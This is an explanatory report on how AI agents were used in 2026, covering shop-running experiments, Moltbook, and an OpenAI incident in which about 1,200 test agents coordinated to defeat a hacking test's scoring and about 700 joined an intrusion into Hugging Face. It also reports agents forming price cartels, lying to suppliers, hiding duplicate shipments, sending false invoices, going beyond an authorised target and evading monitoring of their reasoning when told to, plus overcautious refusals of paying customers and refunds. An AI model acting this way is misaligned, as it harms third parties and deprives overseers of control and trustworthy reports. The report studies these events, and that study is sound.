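But use can be broad across a population even when each person's needs are narrow. If an AI system could do the same 5% of the work in each of 500 occupations, perhaps drafting emails and summarising documents, and people used it only for those tasks, its records would show satisfied users in all 500, although it couldn't do any of the jobs in full. Something like this appears in the ChatGPT data. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in very different occupations used ChatGPT for highly similar activities.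 Getting information was among the top five activities in nearly all occupations, as was making decisions and solving problems.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. The variety in overall use therefore doesn't come only from different people each using it for one task. But individuals may expand only into tasks that ChatGPT does well.

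Researchers use AI for some of their work, but not all of it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) covers a study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, while Anthropic estimates that it takes up 27.6% of researchers' time. Surveyed scientists considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis. In the survey accompanying the June Economic Index, people with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than beginners did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned tasks that need judgement and an understanding of the situation.

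Limited use of AI agents does not prove that their abilities are limited. Johnston and colleagues point out that if ability alone determined adoption, use would be similar wherever the same model was available. At OpenAI, departments such as legal and recruiting increased the share of their tokens generated with Codex from about 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide push that included training sessions. The software was also improving, but abilities rarely change that fast. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use and unusual knowledge of the models, so other companies may not be able to match this increase.

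Waiting for people also holds agents back. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calls human attention the bottleneck.

Habit can't be the whole explanation, however, because people also interrupt agents to correct them, and novices succeed less often. The records probably understate how long agents could work alone, but they can't show by how much. A company could find out by giving agents a random sample of its real tasks, forbidding anyone to help, and having experts grade the results without knowing which came from an agent. Ordinary logs are hard to interpret because users choose the tasks and correct the agents, and this test would remove both influences.

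### What one company's records leave out

Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 but 33% of work-related Claude conversations in a study from the same year. Part of the difference arises because the ChatGPT figure includes personal messages. Claude also attracts more programmers, so neither figure alone shows what people use AI for in general.

Every company also has a commercial interest in what its records show. The Next Web objects that all the figures in the Codex study come from the company that sells Codex. That is a good reason to want outside access to the data. Still, some of the findings do little to promote the products. For example, a median turn of 45 seconds doesn't suggest that most customers have handed their jobs to an agent.

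Anthropic sees only individual actions from agents that its customers build, and it can't reliably join them into complete jobs. An agent that seems to work alone may have an employee checking its output later, in software that Anthropic can't observe. Sampling individual actions also over-represents long jobs, because an agent that takes 200 steps has 100 times as many chances to appear in the sample as one that finishes in two. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session but can't tell whether anyone used the resulting program.

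The largest omission is the agents that work most independently. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions covers only interactive use, in which a person exchanges prompts with Claude. It leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues likewise exclude automated batches of work when they measure how long Codex runs.

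## AI agents that run shops and trade with each other

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, have put agents in charge of small shops to study how they work largely on their own. Most decisions in running a shop, such as what to order and what to charge, are easy, but there are thousands of them, and an early mistake can keep costing money for weeks. Tests of fixed professional tasks, by contrast, end when the agent hands in its work.

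### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

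The shop lost money, most steeply on tungsten cubes, which became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind, though the cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

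Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. With that discount, a snack bought for $2 and priced at $2.50 would sell for $1.88. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

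On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then wrote that it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then worked out that it was April Fool's Day and recorded an imaginary meeting at which security staff had explained everything as a prank. After that, it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this behaviour.

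Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and then Sonnet 4.5, ran the AI shopkeeper, Claudius. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders in a database, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks that lost money largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must check costs and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic.

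Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, and many customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second Claude agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lose the shop the whole sale. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message it calculated the gap between a $15,000 revenue target and the $2,649.20 earned so far as $12,287.25, when it was really $12,350.80. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the boss may have hurt the business because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had the same blind spots. An agent that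 only designed merchandise did much better.

Other mistakes could have caused legal trouble. An engineer proposed locking in a January price for onions, and Cash drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the two sides would settle any difference from the market price. A colleague then mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

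In December 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal got a vending machine run by an AI agent, with a starting balance of $1,000. The agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Few real shops have customers this determined, but any shop run by an agent would attract some once people heard that the agent could be persuaded to give away goods.

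### A simulated year of vending machines

Real shops are a poor way to compare models because tests take a long time and no two shops are alike. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which an agent starts with $500, runs one vending machine for a year and is scored only on its final bank balance. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, while sales vary with the weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

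The second version of the test adds difficulties based on problems with Andon Labs' real machines. The company had seven of these machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In the test, suppliers may overcharge, send something other than what they offered, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. GPT-5.1 had trouble with these additions. It paid one supplier before receiving the details of the order and then learned that the firm had closed.

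| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

These are the standings from late September 2026. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and Astra beat Opus 5 by more than five months of progress at that rate. General ability doesn't guarantee a good result. Anthropic's Fable models are among the strongest on most other tests, but Fable 5.1 earned less than half as much as Opus 5.

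Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach that amount. The estimate is not an average of human players' results, and an ordinary shopkeeper new to the simulation might make far less. It is better evidence that the models miss out on a lot of possible earnings than that most people would beat them.

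### What happens when agents compete

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games between those three models. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol earned 27% less than it did alone, Opus 5.5 earned 12% less and Grok 4.7 earned 25% less, as expected when machines compete for the same customers.

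Some agents have tried to fix prices. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it steered rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Such agreements don't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

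All three September models lied to suppliers, though. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, since models often misremember prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for.

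These tricks take some skill, because the agent has to work out what the supplier believes and which number will persuade it. They are also a reason not to let the agent negotiate for a real firm, which would be responsible for its lies. A high score doesn't seem to require such tricks, since GPT-6 Astra, which has the best result of any model, never lied in Andon Labs' tests.

### Real businesses in 2026

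On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that sells books, candles, snacks and art prints. Its manager is Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. The founders had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

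Luna designed the interior, chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed them by video call. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna didn't tell applicants at the start that their only boss would be an AI, and that it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day but noticed in time to get one employee to come in. People signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna struggled with. When a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline that Slashdot carried. The founders had never expected a profit, and a human manager might also have failed to make one selling candles with rent of $90,000 a year.

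Agents with fewer restrictions have done more harm. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). None earned anything. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it switched to sending invoices that billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them.

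The newest experiment used stronger models and stricter rules. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each came up with five online businesses and started them on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

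| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, and Astra ranked first by doing very little. Fable had the best ideas. It sold energy-code reports to builders and printed funeral programmes at a day's notice. The funeral business took in $338 but lost $503, the largest loss of the 15.

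Fable may have been closer to a profit than the table suggests. Every sale came through Google ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640 ($698 × 4 / 1.7), against costs of about $1,710. This estimate assumes the extra orders would have cost nothing to fill and leaves out the cost of running the model, which can be large. Bottleneck Labs' agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on everything else.

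The experiment had no human comparison group, and most human founders given the same money, rules and 77 hours would probably have lost money too. It is better evidence of how agents run a business than of whether they could eventually make a profit. Andon Labs concludes that the leading models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. The company has some stake in that forecast, since the 15 businesses ran on a platform it built for autonomous companies.

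### Agents that bargain for people

An agent can also buy or sell for someone else, and must then find out what that person wants. Microsoft tested this in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 agents for restaurants and home-repair firms. Each customer agent searched for suitable sellers, asked for offers, compared them and paid. When the search turned up the right sellers, the best models chose almost as well as possible. But every model tended to take the first acceptable offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. In a real market like this, firms would have reason to spend money on faster replies rather than better food.

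Microsoft also let some sellers cheat by inventing awards and reviews, or by hiding instructions to buy from them in messages to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while GPT-4o sent all of its payments to sellers that used the hidden instructions. Both models are now old, so these results show what can go wrong but may not reflect how often it happens today.

In Project Deal, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents bargained with one another to buy and sell real belongings for 69 employees. They struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, or about $22 each. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. The stronger model got better terms, and people with the weaker one generally didn't notice that they were doing worse.

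The sums were small, and the traders were colleagues with little reason to cheat. Still, the agents handled whole transactions, from the first offer to an agreed price, whereas Claudius, even in its second phase, had to ask a person before buying anything. The agents in the November experiment had bank accounts and debit cards, and spent about $3,570 of their $15,000, much of it on advertising.

### What a long-running business demands

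AI agents used to be seriously weak at pursuing a goal for months. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model in the first version of its simulation had runs that failed, with agents misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or falling into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would not have prevented them. The best current models work at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and have largely overcome this weakness in simulation. It is less clear that they have done so in real businesses. Almost all of Bottleneck Labs' agents chose to sleep for most of their 72 hours, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

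Memory over weeks is harder to judge. A simulated year produces 60 to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can hold at once, so an agent that does well must be keeping usable notes. Those notes can also do lasting damage. Grok 4.7 wrote down a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers, which it could then follow without reconsidering. A simulated year also passes quickly and has no landlords, staff or regular customers who remember the manager's earlier promises. The November businesses lasted just over three days, and Luna, which has been running a shop for months, uses an older model, so it is still an open question whether the newest models can keep track of a real business for months.

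Older agents gave in to almost anyone who kept asking. The newest ones bargain hard with suppliers, but some are now too strict with customers. Opus 5.5 refuses refunds, and Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. Resisting a simulated supplier is also easier than resisting a newsroom whose staff share their tricks and try again the next day, and neither Vending-Bench 2 nor the November experiment tested the models under those conditions. These agents have improved, but it would still be rash to let one manage a shop's stock unsupervised.

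The clearest remaining gap is in noticing when something is wrong. A shopkeeper can be wary of a customer who wants to bet on the price of onions without knowing about the Onion Futures Act. The newest models still misjudge such situations, though in different ways. GPT-6.2 Astra read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, and it filed 21 requests for human help in an experiment that allowed none. Gemini 4 Neon asked for less help, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date but kept paying for advertisements for a funeral business that had spent about $840 to make two sales.

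## Groups of AI agents on Moltbook and in OpenAI's July 2026 incident

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In July, a second large group formed by accident when about 1,200 agents in separate OpenAI tests found a way to exchange messages and began to work together. In earlier experiments, agents that bargained over prices mostly dealt with each other in pairs, but these groups had hundreds or thousands of members. People do most paid work in organisations, so to meet OpenAI's economic threshold for AGI, a system probably has to be able to divide up a job, keep agreements and notice when a colleague is wrong.

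### How an agent joins Moltbook

Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities called "submolts". Its creator, Matt Schlicht, built most of it with help from his AI assistant, according to The Decoder. People may read the site but are not supposed to post.

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free harness by the programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal (Fortune, 2026).

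An agent joins Moltbook because its owner tells it to. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis of the site by the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes the steps. The owner points the agent to a file of instructions, and the agent registers itself and receives an access key. The owner then claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. Before publishing a message, Moltbook may require a "reverse captcha", a test meant to keep people out and let software in. A person can still post whatever they want through a program that uses AI to solve the test.

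After that, the agent can keep posting without further prompts. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), Moltbook's instructions tell the agent to add the site to its "heartbeat", a list of chores that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. At each visit, the agent downloads the site's current checklist and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The owner can still set the agent's goals and choose what it writes about.

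### Accounts, owners and subjects

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours, and the site soon claimed 1.5 million. But the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and that only about 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents, one for every 88. Anyone could register more agents with a simple script. On 1 October 2026 Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, but it had linked only 214,000 of them to a verified person. Far fewer agents ever posted than registered, and Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 accounts that posted in the first 40 days.

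Moltbook became famous for its early posts, in which agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

By the summer, posts were about more ordinary subjects. In a sample of 24,538 posts, Exame compared those from the early weeks with those from June to September. The share that mentioned consciousness or existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while the share about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6% and the share about security and permissions doubled to 13.8%. Some of September's most popular posts discussed whether an agent's permission to act should expire. These percentages come from keyword searches, which can give very different results. Exame found references to Crustafarianism in 16.7%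 of early posts, but a study by Ning Li of Tsinghua University put the figure at about 0.5%.

A few accounts had also come to dominate the site. The ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of the summer posts in Exame's sample, compared with 6% for the ten busiest in the early weeks. One averaged 410 posts a day, although the published limit of one post every 30 minutes allows only 48.

Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March, and Moltbook's team joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder quotes a Meta executive who valued the site mainly as a registry that ties each agent to a human owner. Steinberger went to OpenAI to work on personal agents.

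### How much of it came from people

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), an early study of Moltbook, says that no human users take part. The site was intended to work that way, but its open database let anyone post under any agent's name.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at timing. The data covered 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments over 14 days. An agent that runs on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent now and then should produce irregular ones. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

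CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An account that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 20 hours give a CoV well above 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group, and the rest fell in between.

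Li then looked for the first account to raise each of six themes that had drawn attention, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with irregular accounts. Writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Anti-human manifestos began with an account in the middle range. They fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. The evidence on secret languages was mixed.

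Posting times are weaker evidence of autonomy than these results suggest. If an agent visits on a perfect schedule and posts on a random share *p* of its visits, its CoV is √(1 − p). With nobody prompting it, the agent would score 0.95 if it posted on one visit in ten, and would score below 0.5 only if it posted on more than three visits in four. If the owner's laptop is off at night, the score could easily pass 1. But a person who schedules an advertisement every hour would look autonomous. The trace of the six themes is also weak evidence. Li could classify the first author for only four of them, and if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

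Li's own checks are inconclusive. The timing groups had no clear relationship to promotional language or to the owners' profiles, so Li relies on the shutdown to validate them. But Li reports in one passage that the irregular accounts came back first after the shutdown, and in another that the regular ones did.

More direct evidence shows that people produced some of the material that made Moltbook famous. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a coordinated script. People may have produced most of the famous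 material, but nobody has a reliable figure.

### Did the agents influence each other?

Mostly they posted past one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days.

| | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who never returned to their own threads | 91.4% | Reddit authors take part in 30–40% of their threads |
| Interactions that went both ways | 3.3% | 22–60% |
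| Conversations in which no reply got a reply | 85.6% | No figure |
| Comments that neither supported nor disputed the post | 64.6% | No figure |

Open disagreement made up only 0.01% of the links between comments and posts.

The site's instructions explain much of this behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes, and compared each with what the agents did afterwards. New limits on posting changed behaviour at once. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. The agents also had no lasting memory between visits. An agent that can't remember writing a post, and whose checklist doesn't include looking for replies, will not come back to argue. The results therefore show how this harness and these instructions worked, but are poor evidence of whether the models could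 hold a conversation.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found more resemblance to human communities in over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human sites, a few accounts and posts attracted most of the activity, and interest in a post faded in a similar way. But these patterns don't require much social understanding. If a feed puts popular posts at the top and agents comment on whatever they see first, popular posts will get more popular even if no agent cares who wrote them.

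There are some signs of real influence. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted away from the roles their owners had given them and towards the kinds of post that won upvotes. Lasting norms are harder to find. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe an earlier study that found few toxic replies, even to posts urging other agents to act, and interpreted this as a sign of self-regulation. However, models trained to be polite would produce the same result without any norm. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human behaviour or a different kind of social life. The effect of the checklists makes imitation more likely.

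### Cooperation among OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each was supposed to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for other ways to pass. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files while trying to defeat the test's scoring. About 700 of these joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for something useful.

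*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

An agent called PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI removed) did much of the organising. It arrived about ten hours after the group formed and found that the agent that had started the exchange was working on the same task. PHASEONE[big] had a much larger computing budget left, so the older agent sent over its notes. PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should delegate rather than take on everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those sent in the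 group while it was active. It divided problems into parts, took some itself, proposed others to particular agents and asked other agents to check its results.

The agents that accepted assignments often passed parts of them to other agents. Wijk and colleagues followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other coordinators emerged as the intrusion grew, and agents specialised in what they called "lanes".

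The group also developed rules to stop agents from spoiling one another's work. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, agent B owned a shared file that disappeared while B was unresponsive. Its teammate D had a copy, but under the team's rules only B was supposed to replace the file. D tested the copy, looked at how a colleague had handled a similar emergency, and announced a countdown so that anyone could object. Nobody did, and D put the copy in place. When B came back, it thanked D and left the file as it was.

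The same rules could be worthless when agents followed them only in form. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

Some habits spread among the agents without any instruction from OpenAI. On 9 July an agent set up a personal inbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, probably unaware of the first, set up its own because the main list had become too long, and told the others how to use it. A later agent saw a personal inbox and copied the idea, eventually collecting 124 entries in its own. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 did so by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

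### Volunteers and disputes

Agents volunteered even for the group's experiments that could end their run or make them fail their own task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and tried to persuade them to volunteer. One early volunteer announced a dangerous test and then sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

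Many of these volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they had little to lose. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned that carrying on was perhaps already worth almost nothing. Another, KAM1196A, promised to take part but later tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of agents. KAM1196A apparently gave in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. The agent that first proposed one series of these experiments abandoned its own attempt minutes before the end because it decided the risk to its task was too great.

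For most members, helping the group largely meant helping themselves. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the intrusion in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information that the whole group was looking for, 25 had an assignment or a share of the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). Still, agents often shared discoveries that no longer mattered to their own tasks, and the investigators noticed little free-riding.

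The agents quarreled and wasted effort too. One found that someone had changed its code despite its request to hold off. It called whoever had done this reckless or malign, and decided to restore the code and post a veto. PHASEONE[big] complained that too many agents were duplicating work. Agents also drew confident conclusions from very little data. One told a team to prepare for a technical event that it expected at a particular time. The event didn't happen, and others soon rejected the theory. But a different agent later persuaded colleagues to rush their plans because of a similar prediction, which was also wrong.

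The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent asked for consent before emailing a stranger to ask for access to some data. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. More often, the group drew its members into misconduct. Of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the intrusion began, over 90% took part. One reasoned that the intrusion was outside the scope of its task, but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few considered telling a human, but none did.

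### What the group could do that its members could not

Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is clearest for the experiments that ended a volunteer's run. The other agents could learn from what happened, but a lone agent, however capable, would have stopped before it could learn anything. The group also benefited when one agent among hundreds happened to find something that worked, because the rest could be using it within hours.

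Wijk and colleagues don't know how difficult most of the milestones were, and they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents had not reached their main goal by 13 July. They spent much of their effort trying to get past a check that they had read about in a paper but that OpenAI was not using. They sent tens of thousands of messages without correcting that mistake. Copies of one model may share its blind spots, as Claudius and its AI boss seemed to.

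The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. The number of messages is fairly certain, but the accounts of what particular agents did are less certain.

Even with these doubts, the contrast with Moltbook is large.

| | Moltbook, January–March 2026 | OpenAI's test agents, 8–13 July 2026 |
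|---|---|---|
| Agents | 120,811 that posted | About 1,200 |
| Messages | 8 million posts and comments | Over 70,000 messages and files |
| Shared goal | None | A way to pass the test |
| Time at work | Brief scheduled visits | Continuous runs, many lasting days |
| Memory | None between visits | Through the run, apart from some resets |
| Models | Each owner's choice | Nearly all the same model |
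| Source of the working rules | Mainly the site's files | Mainly the agents |

Moltbook and the OpenAI incident differ in every row of the table, and any of these differences could have mattered, so we can't conclude that agents learned to cooperate between January and July. A shared goal and a working memory probably mattered most, since even people would have little reason to return to a conversation without them.

 

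The test agents also had advantages that a mixed group would lack. They often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar problems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with one another. The test agents therefore did not have to learn to cooperate from scratch.

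### What it says about deployed agents

About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest, roughly 35 of the 700, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Some agents also had computing budgets far beyond those of any OpenAI product. The incident is therefore good evidence of what models could do in July under unusual conditions, but weak evidence of what customers' agents were doing.

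Poor containment explains part of what happened. Forlini describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Better isolation would have kept the agents from meeting or from reaching another company, but it would not have changed their ability to divide up work once they met. Developers can also use that ability on purpose, as Anthropic did when it had about 950 agents search DNA databases.

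Burnell and colleagues prefer to attribute ability to the whole system rather than the model alone, and on that view a team of agents could count as one system. This team's abilities were still narrow in one respect, because nearly all its work was in software, where an agent can run something and see at once whether it works. A group that had to agree on a hospital's budget would not get such quick feedback, and neither Moltbook nor the July incident tested that kind of task.

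An employer would also need agents to stay within the job they were given. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

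After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI does not say how many times it ran the test or whether other agents were present to urge the model on, as they were in July. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where it told the models to evade monitoring. Investigators relied heavily on such reasoning to work out what the July agents were doing and why.

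## Discoveries in mathematics and science made by AI

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Few professional mathematicians could do the same, so in mathematics the best systems are far above the well-educated adult whom Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard. The implications for research in general are less clear, because most research lacks two advantages of mathematics, where the question is usually fixed in advance and a computer can check the answer.

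### The unit distance conjecture

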